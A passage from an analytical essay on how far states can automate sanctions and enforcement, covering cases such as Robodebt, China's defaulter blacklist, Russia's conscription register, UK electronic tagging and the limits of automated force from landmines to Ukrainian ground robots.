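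Another British law passed in 2025 lets the welfare department require banks to look for signs that claimants aren't eligible, such as savings above £16,000. The government says a member of staff will look into each case before changing a payment. It planned to introduce the checks in stages from 2026. Some savings, such as certain compensation payments, don't count towards the limit, but a bank may not know where the money came from. In 2025 Britain also relaxed its general restriction on fully automated decisions, provided that people can ask for a human to review them.

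In the United States, a 2025 law requires states to start checking by January 2027 that many adults on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, are working, studying or volunteering for 80 hours a month. States have to use existing data where they can. People whose records don't show enough hours will have to send proof or lose their insurance. When Arkansas tried a similar rule in 2018, about 18,000 people lost coverage within months, many apparently for not reporting their hours rather than not working them.

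Tax offices have automated more of their decisions than welfare agencies have, with less trouble. Since 2017 German law has allowed tax offices there to assess a return entirely by machine if nothing about it calls for an official. Taxpayers can ensure that an official sees their return by writing in a free-text box on the form. In 2025 the state of North Rhine-Westphalia began testing AI in four tax offices to help choose which returns can be processed without an official. Employers and banks report most of the figures in a simple return directly, so the machine has the data it needs. A wrong tax bill is also less likely than a stopped benefit to leave someone without money for food.

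### Who stopped these systems

Staff warned against Robodebt from the beginning. Government lawyers advised in 2014 that income averaging was probably unlawful. In 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, sent the head of her department detailed warnings that the system was creating debts that people did not owe. Managers went ahead both times. Taylor could not have delayed the scheme by refusing to issue debts, because the software issued most of them without her.

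Tribunal rulings did not stop the scheme at first either. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled that an averaged debt had no legal basis, and he did the same in four more cases. An appeal would have taken the question to a higher court and made the answer public. The government instead accepted the loss in those five cases and kept sending letters to everyone else. Later that year it did not renew Carney's appointment.

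Claimants ended the scheme by suing. When Madeleine Masterton went to the Federal Court in early 2019, the government recalculated her debt as zero, which left her with little to sue over. Legal aid lawyers then brought a case for Deanna Amato. In November 2019, a few days after it stopped relying on averaging alone, the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. It began to refund the money the next year. The class action added A$112 million in compensation. Evidence from the royal commission later strengthened the claimants' case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

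Michigan's claimants also had to go to court. Lawyers at a university clinic noticed a surge in fraud cases and complained to the federal labour department. A union and several claimants sued in April 2015, and within months the agency stopped letting MiDAS decide fraud cases by itself. A second lawsuit took until 2022, when Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages and the state settled for US$20 million. By then, many people had spent years paying debts they didn't owe.

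Amsterdam tested Smart Check against its caseworkers before relying on it. A council of welfare recipients and their advocates opposed the project throughout, but the city went ahead with the pilot. The alderman responsible ended the project in November 2023, when the results showed that the software worked no better than the caseworkers. The city had spent about €500,000 on it. HMRC restored its payroll check only after journalists at The Detail and The Guardian reported on families who had lost their child benefit.

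One driver's challenge exposed the fault in the English motorway cameras after four years. Lightwood says the road agency told his department about it on 10 September 2025 and discovered the following month that the fault was national. On 17 October the agency told its camera supplier to stop sending the affected data to the police. That single instruction had an effect that would once have required thousands of officers to stop using their speed guns.

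The argument's second premise, that machines are taking over decisions and sanctions, is right for rules like these. Robodebt passed the refusal test for its caseworkers, because the debts would have gone out whatever they did. It still depended on a much smaller group of technicians who ran the software and managers and ministers who kept it going. The courts could stop Robodebt and MiDAS because both governments obeyed the law once they had lost, but a ruler who ignored the courts could have kept sending the letters.

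## Sanctions that need no official to carry them out

Robodebt's software could send a debt letter without a caseworker, but the agency still had to collect the money. If the claimant ignored the letter, the agency could pass the debt to a collector, who had to find the person and get them to pay. The agency could also deduct the debt from the claimant's next benefit payment or tax refund, which the claimant could not obstruct because the government already held the money.

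The subtraction is a self-executing sanction, because it takes effect with no official acting in the individual case. The state keeps a record of each person's status, and a bank, ticket office or other essential service checks the record before serving them. When the status changes, the service stops. The state may run the service itself or order a private company to check the record.

Only the last step, carrying out the sanction, has to be automatic. A judge may spend months deciding whether someone belongs on a list, but once the name is added, the sanction takes effect automatically.

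### China's list of judgment defaulters

Since 2013 Chinese courts have kept a public list of people who refuse to obey a judgment, mainly debtors who could pay but don't. Airlines and railways check buyers' identity cards and passports against the list and refuse the sale if they find a match. By July 2019 the list had more than 14.5 million names and had blocked sales of about 27.3 million plane tickets and nearly 6 million train tickets, according to Xinhua's *Chinese courts blacklist over 14.5 mln defaulters* (2019). A court official told China Daily (2016) that the aim was to make defaulters "feel inconvenienced in every aspect of their lives", and that 44 government departments were helping.

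China Daily's *Blacklist forces 2.5m to comply with court orders* (2018) reported that 2.46 million (23 percent) of the 10.59 million people and companies listed by mid-2018 had complied. The ticket ban did not cause all of this compliance. Some debtors would have paid late anyway, and the authorities had detained 155,000 defaulters the year before.

In the first half of 2025, China's courts added another 1.033 million names to their list of defaulters, slightly fewer than a year earlier, according to GMT8 Press' *Supreme Court* (2025). The country's top court calls the decline a sign that its measures work, but judges may instead be listing a smaller share of defaulters.

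Some defaulters get around the list. *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings* (Cao, 2026) describes a debtor named Gu who took 25 trips abroad despite the ban. When the court froze his bank account, he linked his parents-in-law's bank cards to his payment app and made more than 100 transfers of over 10,000 yuan each. A court eventually convicted him. Chinese courts held 4,461 people criminally accountable for defying judgments in 2025, probably fewer than one for every 400 names they added to the list that year.

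### Red health codes in Henan

During the covid pandemic, people in China carried a health code on their phones and scanned in at stations, shops and offices. A red code, meant for infected people and their close contacts, barred the holder from travelling or entering public places.

In June 2022, customers of four rural banks in Henan province set out for the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand savings they could not withdraw. Several told Luo (2022) that their health codes had been green when they left home and turned red when they scanned in at the city's main station. Investigators later found that 1,317 depositors had received red codes for no medical reason. Two senior officials in the city's pandemic command made the decision and three others carried it out, according to Shine's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama*. Following each depositor around the clock would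 have taken about 4,000 officers working eight-hour shifts.

Staff at stations and doorways still had to turn away people with red codes. But they had good reason to think they were stopping an infection, so someone who would have refused to break up a protest might have enforced a red code without hesitating.

More depositors reported red codes three weeks after the city punished those responsible. Many said their codes turned green as soon as they phoned the city's hotline, according to Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022). On 10 July hundreds of depositors nevertheless gathered outside the central bank's Zhengzhou branch, where security men, many in plain white shirts, dragged them away. The next day the authorities promised to start repaying depositors with smaller balances.

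### Russia's conscription register

Russia is building the most ambitious system of this kind. In 2022 a man who ignored a mobilisation summons risked a fine of 3,000 roubles, as Meduza's *Putin dismisses talk of another mobilization as ‘nonsense.’* (2026) explains. A law passed in 2023 created a series of automatic penalties for men who avoid the draft:

1. The draft office posts a summons in an electronic register, and a ban on leaving the country begins at once.
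2. After seven days the summons counts as delivered, even if the man has not seen it.
3. If he fails to report, further bans are due 20 days after the deadline. He may not drive, register a vehicle, borrow money, buy or sell property, or register as self-employed.

According to Meduza (2024), the defence ministry's register sends the list of barred men to the border service of the FSB, Russia's security service. In the first known case, in September 2025, border guards stopped a man on the list. They told him that the ban was in their database and there was nothing they could do, IStories (2025) reported.

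The law imposed bans that the software could not yet reliably enforce. At the end of 2025, the lawyer Artem Klyga said that most men with a summons could still leave Russia and that there was no working procedure for enforcing the other bans. Meduza's *Russia’s conscription system will become year-round starting January 1* (2025) reported that a man who had received formal notice of the restrictions could still take out loans. IStories' *Conscripts in Moscow Were Notified They Are Banned From Leaving the Country* (2024) reported that banks had warned the central bank in 2024 that they couldn't apply the bans because the state had given them no technical rules or channel for the data.

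The exit ban has since become harder to avoid. In April 2026 Belarus closed a popular way round it by stopping barred Russians at its border, according to The Moscow Times' *Belarus Closes Transit Route for Russian Military Conscripts* (2026). Idite Lesom, a group that helps Russians avoid the army, knew of 73 conscripts who had tried to leave directly from Russia by the end of August, and 23 of them failed. Fourteen of those who failed were among the 23 men who contacted the group after 18 August. The national failure rate may be lower, because men who expect trouble are more likely to contact the group, as it warns in *In Russia, conscripts are increasingly not allowed to leave the country*.

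The register also contains errors. CIT (2026), a team of volunteers who track the Russian army, reports that guards stopped a 24-year-old reservist at Krasnodar airport in September. He had answered his summons in November 2025, but the register listed him as having failed to appear. The law doesn't allow exit bans on reservists.

These bans are meant to get men to report to the draft office on their own by making it harder to flee and more unpleasant to stay, but they can't physically force anyone into uniform. Moscow has used the police against men who don't report. In November 2024, according to IStories, officers detained a 19-year-old student and took him to a draft office by force after face recognition cameras had allegedly identified him as a draft dodger.

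### Deductions from benefits and bank accounts

Britain deducts debts from benefits. In May 2026, about 3.3 million households on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, received less than their full entitlement because of a deduction, according to *Universal Credit deductions statistics June 2025 to May 2026*. That was 47 percent of households on Universal Credit. The deductions averaged £53 and totalled about £175 million that month.

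This works only while a person is claiming benefits. Since 24 June 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has also had the power to take old benefit debts from the bank accounts of people who have stopped claiming, and thinkmoney, a financial company, says that it planned to phase this in from October. The procedure in the code of practice published by DWP (2026) is slow:

- Staff try to contact the debtor at least four times.
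- They obtain at least three months of statements from the bank, which may not warn its customer for up to three months.
- They work out what the debtor can afford and propose either regular deductions or a lump sum. For a lump sum, the bank sets the money aside immediately.
- The debtor has a month to object and, if the department goes ahead, another month to ask for a review.
- The bank then pays the department.

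People therefore decide every case, and only the payment is automatic. In 2025, after a pause during the pandemic, HMRC brought back a similar power for unpaid tax. It uses the power only on accounts holding at least £5,000, according to Bloomberg Tax's *HMRC Publishes Taxpayer Rights on Direct Tax Debt Recovery Plan* (2026).

Neither power works if the account is empty. If a debtor moves the money to avoid a deduction, the DWP can ask a court to ban them from driving for up to two years, provided they owe at least £1,000 and don't need to drive for a living. Alison McGovern, then the employment minister, described this to The Independent as a "backstop power". The ban doesn't disable the car, so someone still has to stop a disqualified driver who keeps driving.

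### Interlocks and speed limiters

An ignition interlock closes that gap for one offence. It is a breath tester wired to the car's starter, and the engine won't start if the driver's breath alcohol is above a set limit. The driver must take further tests during the journey. A failed test sets off an alarm and is recorded, but it does not cut the engine, because stopping suddenly in traffic would be dangerous.

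Courts and licensing authorities across the United States order ignition interlocks for drunk drivers. In a 2011 review of 15 studies, Randy Elder and colleagues found that drivers with an interlock were typically about two-thirds less likely to be rearrested for drunk driving than those without one. The difference disappeared once the interlock was removed, which suggests that it had prevented drunk driving without lastingly changing how people drove. In many programmes, only a small share of eligible offenders had one fitted, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

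Speed limiters are less strict. New cars in the European Union have had to include speed assistance since July 2024, but drivers can override it or switch it off. A Virginia law that took effect in July 2026 goes further by letting courts order a device that holds a reckless driver's car to the speed limit.

Both devices restrict a car, so the driver can still borrow another one. They also need a mechanic to fit them and someone to read the data. The police have to deal with drivers who borrow a car or never have the device fitted.

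### What a change in a record can do

A bank balance exists only as an entry in the bank's records, so the bank can remove the money by changing the entry, and the customer has nothing physical to defend. A company directorship and the legal title to a house are also entries in records. A seat on a train, a border crossing and the house itself are physical, so only a barrier or another person can keep out someone who ignores the record.

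| Sanction | What the record does by itself | What force has to do if the person ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction from a bank account | Moves the money | Nothing, if the account has money in it |
| Ban on registering a business | Blocks the registration | Close a business that trades anyway |
| Ticket ban | Blocks the booking | Remove a passenger without a ticket |
| Exit ban | Alerts the border guard | Hold the traveller back |
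| Driving ban | Cancels the licence | Stop the car |

A ban on buying train tickets depends on force, though the force is almost never visible because hardly anyone tries to push their way onto a train. If no one ever removed passengers without tickets, many defaulters would presumably travel without them. But a deduction from a bank account would work just as well in a country with no police, as long as the bank obeyed the order.

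Self-executing sanctions can replace force when the state wants something that exists as a record, usually money, and the person keeps it where the state can reach it. They can also discourage people who have a lot to lose. They do much less against someone who can get by without what the sanction takes away, or when the state needs to physically move someone.

### Cash, homes and crowds

A person with cash and friends can avoid many of the effects of these sanctions. Gu lived on his in-laws' bank cards, and more than 85,000 people have used Idite Lesom's services in four years, according to Meduza's *How to avoid military conscription and pressure to sign an army contract*. A state can respond by freezing the helpers' accounts too, and abolishing cash would make helpers easier to find. But each punished helper may have friends who can help them in turn, and punishing people who owed nothing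 gives them a grievance. The sanctions work best on people who are isolated or whose friends are too frightened or too poor to help.

A household that refuses to leave its home is harder still. If the dispute is about rent, the state may not need to move anyone. Britain, for example, sometimes deducts more than its usual limit from a family's benefits to prevent an eviction. If the state wants the building, it can transfer the title in seconds and cut off the electricity and water, but the family can stay inside while neighbours bring water and candles, and stopping the neighbours takes guards. A remotely controlled lock could keep the family out if they all left at once, so one of them would stay at home.

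These sanctions work best against a crowd before it forms. The red codes kept many depositors away from Zhengzhou, and a state that controls trains and phones could do the same to many more people. Once people are in the square, blocking their tickets home gives them no reason to leave. In February 2022, during the truckers' protest in Ottawa, Canadian banks froze about 280 accounts on the government's orders. Some protesters may have left as a result, but police still had to clear the streets and made nearly 200 arrests. In Iran, Anastasopoulos and Lian write, cameras that detected women without headscarves did not prevent a huge uprising in January 2026. The government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

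A ruler could let the crowd go home, identify everyone from the camera footage and freeze their bank accounts the next morning. This might well deter a second protest without a single arrest, but it might also bring back 100,000 people who can no longer buy food. Freezing accounts also wouldn't help a ruler whose palace the crowd has already entered.

### Administrators, banks and help desks

A few people could refuse to carry out these sanctions. If the DWP's enforcement team declined to issue deductions, the deductions would stop. Banks could refuse to pay, but the law penalises banks that don't comply. Russian banks delayed the loan bans for at least a year by pointing out that they had no instructions they could follow. This kind of delay is safer than open refusal, but it lasts only until the state writes the instructions.

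Some people enforce more than the law seems to require. Rights groups cited in Meduza's *Some Russian notaries won’t certify powers of attorney for draft-age men* (2026) say that some notaries in Moscow and the Samara region have refused to certify documents that would let someone else represent a conscript at the draft office unless he proves that he has no summons pending.

The exit ban fails the refusal test as long as guards staff the border, because they can refuse to enforce it. The guards who said they could do nothing could have let the man through, though at some risk to themselves because the database showed that he was barred. If every guard did this, the ban would have no effect. An automatic gate that stayed shut would take that choice away from them, unless a traveller climbed over it and they had to decide whether to stop him.

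Administrators have the most power to help people secretly. Hackers who broke into the Russian register's developer found that the system let someone delete a man's record or cancel his summons without leaving an obvious trace, Meduza reported. Whoever has that access could protect a friend, sell exemptions or spare a whole town. In Zhengzhou, the three people who carried out the order to turn the codes red could have refused, and their superiors would then have needed someone else with access. The guards at the station could not have made the same choice, because nobody had told them whom they were stopping.

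## Electronic monitoring as custody

Like Russia's exit ban, an electronic tag limits where a person may go, but the area is much smaller, often a single home, and no guard stands at its edge. Governments use tags partly to avoid sending people to prison, so a tag might automate custody, or it might automate only detection, with police and prison officers still providing custody if the wearer disobeys. We can tell which by following what happens after a wearer leaves home.

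### How the devices work

The Ministry of Justice's *Electronic Monitoring Statistics Publication, England and Wales* (2026) lists four types of device:

- A curfew tag is a radio transmitter on the ankle. It signals every few seconds to a base unit in the wearer's home. If the signal disappears during curfew hours, the base unit reports this to a monitoring centre, but it cannot tell where the wearer has gone.
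- A location tag works out its position from GPS satellites and sends it over the mobile phone network. Software compares the position with a map of places where the wearer must stay or must not go.
- An alcohol tag tests the wearer's sweat, typically every half hour. Alcohol takes time to reach the skin, so the tag detects a drink some time after the wearer has had it.
- A non-fitted device is one that people on immigration bail carry with them. At intervals they have to prove that they are the person holding it, for example with a fingerprint.

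The American phone app SmartLINK works much like a non-fitted device. Documented (2025) reports that it uses face recognition, voice identification and GPS to confirm where immigrants are when they check in. Matching a face at check-in is easier than finding one in a crowd because the software compares the new photograph only with pictures of the same person.

Ankle tags have a sensor that detects when someone cuts the strap. In March 2026, 57 percent of people with a device in England and Wales had a location tag, 31 percent a curfew tag and 18 percent an alcohol tag, according to the Prisoners' Advice Service. Some had more than one.

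### From an alert to an arrest

Take a man in England whose curfew runs from 7 pm to 7 am and who walks out at 8 pm on Monday. The National Audit Office's *Electronic monitoring* (2026) describes what should follow:

1. The tag's signal disappears, and an alert reaches a 24-hour monitoring centre that the contractor Serco runs.
2. Serco's staff review the alert and decide whether it looks like a real breach.
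3. If it does, Serco has until 10 am on Tuesday to notify the police or probation service, and until noon on Wednesday to send the evidence.
4. An official reads the evidence and decides whether to ignore the breach, warn the man or have him arrested.
5. If the decision is to arrest him, police officers go and find him.

In this example, Serco's contract allowed it 40 hours to send the evidence. The limit varies from 29 to 53 hours, depending on when the breach happens, and Serco has to act faster for a small group of very dangerous people. In February 2026 it took 20 hours on average.

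The table shows who responds to a breach and the most serious likely result. The numbers are for 30 September 2026 and come from the Ministry of Justice's *Electronic monitoring caseload*.

| Why the person has a tag | People | Who responds | Most serious likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release from prison | 10,290 | Probation service | Return to prison |
| Court bail | 9,060 | Police | Jail until trial |
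| Immigration bail | 4,041 | Home Office | Detention or prosecution |
| Court sentence | 4,003 | Probation service | Return to court |
| Very high risk | 102 | Probation service, police or Home Office | Return to prison or detention |

Probation officers also make judgements that alerts cannot replace. A checklist for officers in HM Inspectorate of Probation's *Electronic monitoring* (2026) covers whether a tag suits the person's health and home, whether the right equipment is fitted, and whether the data confirm what the person is telling them.

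### Numbers, costs and caseloads

The tagging total for England and Wales was 27,496, down from a peak of 28,847 in April. Part of the fall came from removing expired orders from the records, according to Solicitor News' *Electronic tagging numbers drop after data clean-up reveals expired monitoring orders* (2026). The government expects to tag up to 22,000 more people a year from 2027. Under a law passed in January 2026, many prisoners now leave prison after serving a third of their sentence, then wear a tag for a time.

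No US agency publishes a regular national count of people on electronic monitoring. The Vera Institute of Justice, a research organisation, estimated that American courts, probation and parole agencies had about 150,000 adults on monitoring in 2021. Morrissey's *ICE Is Putting Ankle Monitors on People Who Show Up* (2025) reports that ICE, the immigration agency, was monitoring more than 182,000 people in late August 2025, for an average of over 700 days each. Kocher's *Trump Administration Orders Massive Expansion of GPS Ankle Monitors for Immigrants* puts the peak at about 375,000 in late 2022, when ICE's use of the SmartLINK app was at its highest. Monitoring by app can expand quickly because nobody has to attach a device to each person.

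In March 2025 SmartLINK tracked roughly 87 percent of the people in the programme (Hankinson, 2025). In June ICE told its staff to put ankle monitors on everyone in the programme "whenever possible" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *ICE moves to shackle some 180,000 immigrants with GPS ankle monitors*, 2025). Three months later 29,089 people, or about 16 percent, wore one (Sanchez, *ICE increasing use of ankle monitors for non-detained migrants, new data shows*, 2025). The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's entry on the expansion lists a federal lawsuit filed in June 2026.

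Monitoring costs far less than locking someone up. The National Audit Office puts the cost of tagging at £4,900 a year per person, or about £13 a day. A prison place in England and Wales cost about £54,000 in 2023–24, or £147 a day. ICE has said its monitoring programme costs under $4.20 per person per day and detention about $152, though ankle monitors cost more than the app. Scripps News reports that the company supplying them won a contract initially valued at $1.02 billion, and that its parent company is also the largest private operator of ICE detention centres.

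The British figure excludes police and court costs. Police chiefs estimated that the planned expansion would cost their forces about £20 million a year, or roughly £900 for each additional person tagged. A tag also saves money only if the person would otherwise have been in prison, and tagging someone a court would have released anyway adds £13 a day.

Much of the saving comes from using fewer staff. England and Wales have roughly one prison officer for every four prisoners. The probation service there has funding for 183 tagging specialists, about one for every 78 tagged people it is responsible for, although ordinary probation officers do most of the supervision. In the United States, some of the ICE contractor's case workers were each handling 300 or more people, The Guardian reported in 2022.

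### What tags do to reoffending

The best-known evidence comes from Argentina's Buenos Aires province, where chance largely decided which judge handled a case. Some judges often let defendants wear an electronic tag at home instead of waiting in jail, and others almost never did. Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky (2013) used this difference between judges to compare similar defendants. Of 386 who had worn a tag, 13 percent were later rearrested, against 22 percent of those released from prison. After allowing for remaining differences between the groups, Di Tella and Schargrodsky estimated that tagging lowered the rearrest rate by 11 to 16 percentage points.

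Later studies elsewhere also suggest that tagging leads to less reoffending than prison. Jenny Williams and Don Weatherburn, who also used differences between judges, found that non-violent offenders in New South Wales, Australia, were 16 percentage points less likely to reoffend within two years if they served their sentence on a tag than if they went to prison. A French study of people sentenced in the early 2000s found a smaller fall in reconvictions, of 6 to 7 points over five years.

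These studies compare a tag with prison, so the benefit may come from avoiding prison rather than from the monitoring. Prisoners can lose their jobs and homes and make friends with other criminals. The studies also mostly measure what people did after the tag came off, but people can commit crimes while wearing it that prison would have prevented. In 2008 a man wearing a tag in Buenos Aires province murdered a family of four, and the province then almost stopped using tags.

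Roman Rivera's study of Cook County, which includes Chicago, compares electronic tagging with both release and jail. Tagged defendants missed fewer court dates and committed fewer minor crimes than they would have if released without a tag, but they picked up more new cases for breaking the tag's rules. They committed more minor crimes than they would have in jail, where they would have had little opportunity, but their cases ended better. Rivera concluded that tags may be a reasonable substitute for jail, but doubted that they prevented enough serious crime to justify using them on people who would otherwise go free.

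British evaluations from 2025 are more favourable to the monitoring itself. The National Audit Office reports that curfew tags were associated with reoffending rates about 8 percentage points lower for suspended sentences and 11 points lower for community orders, and location tags with a fall of about 7 points for some crimes, such as theft and robbery. Another evaluation, based on court records, found smaller differences for curfew tags, and alcohol tags had no significant effect on returns to prison. People with a stable home are easier to tag and may be less likely to reoffend anyway, so some of the difference may not be due to the tags. Nobody yet knows how long the effect lasts after the tag comes off.

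Location tags also help the police investigate crimes. In 19 police force areas, software compares the movements of tagged thieves and burglars with the times and places of reported crimes. It can place a wearer at the scene or rule one out, and the evaluation estimated that it had prevented 16,000 unnecessary arrests.

These figures leave out the burdens on wearers. The Amica Center, which gives legal help to immigrants, describes anxiety, stigma and difficulty keeping a job among people on ankle monitors. Many American courts also charge wearers a daily fee.

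### False alarms and missing tags

Tags in England and Wales produce between 530,000 and 3 million alerts a year, according to a review that the National Audit Office cites. The width of that range shows how poor the records are. Serco's staff have to look at every alert. If each took five minutes, this would be full-time work for between 25 and 140 people.

Serco sends evidence to officials for between 10 and 50 percent of alerts. Officials record an outcome in at most about a quarter of those cases, and nearly half of the recorded outcomes are "no further action". Out of 1,000 alerts, then, only about 10 to 70 have a recorded outcome other than "no further action". The number that led to action could be higher, because most outcomes go unrecorded.

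Many alerts have an innocent cause. Software errors produce 3 to 10 percent of them. Location tags can lose their signal inside large buildings or where phone coverage is poor, and they stop working if the wearer doesn't charge them. Wisconsin Watch, a news organisation, reported in 2018 that the state's monitoring centre lost contact with about 900 wearers more than 50,000 times in a single month, and that some people went to jail because of faulty equipment. Even when the wearer really is absent, the reason can be innocent, such as a trip to hospital.

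When a tag's battery goes flat, the monitoring centre cannot tell whether the wearer forgot to charge it or let it run down before leaving town. Treating every lost signal as an escape would send police to thousands of homes unnecessarily, but waiting a day to see whether the signal returns gives anyone who has fled a day's head start.

In March 2026, 24 percent of people ordered to wear a tag by courts and other bodies in England and Wales, about 8,900 people, were recorded as not having one, though some of their orders had expired. Serco fitted a tag within the standard two visits for only 45 percent of adults in 2025 and 62 percent in early 2026. Some visits failed because people were out or refused the tag, or because the order had the wrong address. Serco could still meet its main target for fitting tags, because the target counts visits made rather than tags fitted.

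Criminal Justice Joint Inspectorates' *Electronic monitoring in practice* (October 2026) warns that the new sentencing law will add to the demands on the staff who respond. The inspectors examined 180 cases and judged that 55 percent of curfew and location tags were fitted promptly, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Inspectors Find Electronic Tags Were Often Installed Late* (2026). About one person in five waited more than two weeks. Six prisons have tried fitting tags before release, which removes the need to find people at home.

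### Software that supervises

Probation and parole officers traditionally meet the people they supervise, ask how they are living and report serious breaches to a court or parole board. Software can be used to set how often they meet. In Philadelphia, a statistical model identified people as unlikely to commit a serious crime, and Geoffrey Barnes and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 1,559 of them either to normal supervision or to officers with about 400 cases each. Those with the busier officers had far fewer meetings, and 16 percent of them faced new charges within a year, compared with 15 percent of those under normal supervision. The program saved labour by cutting meetings that seem to have had little effect, and the software was used only to select whose meetings to cut.

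Machines can also replace meetings with probation officers. New York City has long let low-risk people on probation report to a kiosk, which scans their hand to identify them and asks whether they have moved or been arrested. In 2025 the British government announced a trial in which people on probation film themselves answering questions on their phones. Software checks that the right person is speaking and alerts an officer if something seems wrong. The Government Office for Science's *Emerging technologies for offender rehabilitation* (2026) summarises a 2024 meeting where experts thought that apps and chatbots helped when they supported a person's relationship with a probation officer, but not when they replaced it.

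Software could save more work by sorting alerts. The National Audit Office watched a police force handle breaches and found that the force often seemed to treat a short technical fault much like the long disappearance of a high-risk offender. A program could rank alerts by length, time of day and the wearer's record. The probation service is developing a system that would message wearers as soon as they broke a condition, so that someone ten minutes late for curfew could hurry home before an official became involved.

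### Automation inside prisons

Prisons have automated much of the watching and some of the locking. In many, an officer in a control room opens and shuts doors on several corridors. Singapore has replaced some headcounts with face recognition, and Hong Kong has tested wristbands that track prisoners' heart rates and cameras that flag fights. MIT Technology Review reported in December 2025 that Securus, an American prison phone company, had trained a language model on years of recorded calls to look for signs of planned crimes. Prisoners cannot choose an encrypted service, so their calls are unusually easy to monitor.

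Prison staff still break up fights, search cells, take prisoners to hospital and bring food and medicine. Unlike an electronic tag, a locked steel door can hold someone without human help, but the person behind it will need water within days. When thousands of prison officers in New York State went on strike in February 2025, prisoners spent most of the day locked in their cells, and the governor sent in the National Guard to keep the prisons running and the prisoners fed.

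### If nobody responds to the alert

An ankle tag can't physically stop its wearer from leaving, the way an ignition interlock stops a drunk driver's car from starting. Two Brazilian cases from late 2025 show how much enforcement depends on people. Former president Jair Bolsonaro, who was under house arrest, used a soldering iron on his tag shortly after midnight. An alert went out, officers at the house checked the tag, a judge ordered his detention and police took him away that morning. A month later, the tag of Silvinei Vasques, a former head of the highway police, stopped transmitting. He had left home before police came to look for him, and officers in Paraguay caught him at the airport in Asunción.

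In a trial running until the spring of 2027, London's Metropolitan Police will not act on curfew or battery breaches of less than an hour unless the tag's wearer poses a particular risk, according to Black Country Radio's *Police to reduce enforcement of minor tag breaches*. The force deals with more than 100 tag breaches a day, and one sergeant said "there are not enough cops". The tags will still detect these short absences, but most people on court bail can in effect miss almost an hour of their curfew without police action.

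Tags therefore automate the detection of a breach but fail the refusal test as custody. If the police stopped responding, the alerts would continue only until the batteries, which the wearers charge themselves, ran out. Many wearers would probably stay at home for a while out of habit or fear of later punishment, but those who most wanted to leave could do so.

Electronic tags let a small number of officers restrict a large number of people, as long as most of those people obey. Holding all 27,496 tagged people in prison would take nearly 7,000 officers at the usual ratio. But if one in ten of them left home on the same evening, and each arrest took two officers four hours, the police would need about 2,750 eight-hour shifts to bring them back, on top of their normal work.

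A government could reduce its need for officers by making the alert trigger an automatic penalty, such as a cut in benefits for each hour outside. This would give wearers a reason to stay at home even if no officer came. It would also punish people for lost signals and trips to hospital, and it would do little to deter someone who had already decided to flee.

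## Why physical force is the least automated link

When a man in England breaks his curfew, police officers have to go and find him, because no police force has a machine that can bring him back. Yet machines that could kill him on his own doorstep have existed for centuries. The argument's third premise, that physical force lags behind the other links, is too broad to test as it stands, because force covers at least four tasks:

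- killing people or keeping them out of an area
- dispersing a crowd
- seizing a person without injuring them
- holding that person afterwards

A machine can kill without any information about its victim, but to seize someone without harming them, it has to identify the right person, adjust its grip as they struggle, and stop when they give in.

### Landmines, spring guns and sentry guns

A landmine explodes under anything heavy enough to set it off, and a spring gun fires when someone pulls a wire tied to its trigger. Both operate at level 10 of the automation scale, because no one approves the shot or can call it off. Both work without identifying the target or judging whether to fire, so a mine can explode under a soldier, a smuggler or a child. Landmine Monitor, a yearly survey by campaigners against mines, recorded 5,757 casualties of mines and leftover explosives in 2023. Of the casualties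 whose status was known, 84 percent were civilians.

English landowners set spring guns against poachers until Parliament banned most of them in 1827. In 1967, after break-ins at an empty farmhouse in Iowa, a farmer named Edward Briney fixed a shotgun to a bed, aimed it at leg height, and ran a wire from the trigger to the bedroom door. It shot Marvin Katko, who had come to steal old jars. The state's supreme court upheld damages of $30,000 because Briney could not lawfully use a device to inflict force that would have been illegal in person.

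East Germany used a similar method on its own citizens. From about 1970 it mounted tens of thousands of SM-70s on the fence along its border with West Germany. They fired metal fragments along the fence when someone disturbed a wire. They enforced a ban on leaving the country much more directly than Russia's conscription register does, and they would have fired even with no guards present. But they needed people to protect them. In 1976 Michael Gartenschläger, a former political prisoner, took two of them off the fence from the western side, and an East German squad shot him dead when he came for a third. East Germany removed the devices by the end of 1984, after West Germany had backed large loans to it.

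A sentry gun adds a camera and software to the spring gun. South Korea tested one, the SGR-A1, on its border with the North in 2010. It could spot a person in the dark and ask for a password, but a soldier was supposed to approve any shot. On Israel's border with Gaza, soldiers in control rooms aimed and fired machine guns mounted on towers. On 7 October 2023, Hamas used drones to bomb the guns and the communications towers, and its fighters broke through the fence. Remote guns let a few soldiers guard a long border, but an attacker who cuts the communications link can disable many guns at once.

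### Remote and autonomous killing in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced the largest number of machines that use force, and the degree of human control over them varies widely. A weapon is remote-controlled if a person steers it and decides each shot. It is supervised if software does some of this but a person chooses the target or can call off the attack. It is autonomous if it attacks without anyone choosing the particular target.

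In December 2024, Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade attacked a Russian position near Lyptsi, in the Kharkiv region, with no Ukrainian soldiers on the field. The Counteroffensive's *Inside Ukraine's historic first all-drone assault on Russian positions* (2025) describes about 30 machines, including ground robots with machine guns or explosives, large copters that dropped munitions, and a small drone carrying an assault rifle. The brigade rehearsed the attack three times. The attack took an hour or two, and one robot got stuck in the mud.

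Every machine had its own pilot, so the assault fails the refusal test, because no machine would have moved if its pilot had refused. Fewer than 100 soldiers took part, including planners and support staff, or about three people per machine. The brigade's spokesman put the number at 100 or more (Mostavlyuk, 2024, *Ukraine carries out first fully robotic operation at frontline*). Infantry still had to move in straight afterwards to secure the position.

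Ukraine has since expanded its fleet of ground robots quickly. Its industry delivered 15,000 to front-line units in 2025, up from 2,000 the year before, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reports that the robots carried out 7,511 missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August. Most of these missions delivered supplies or brought back the wounded. In *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, Bidochko (2026) writes that combat accounts for only 2 percent of ground-robot tasks in the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a ground-robot battalion.

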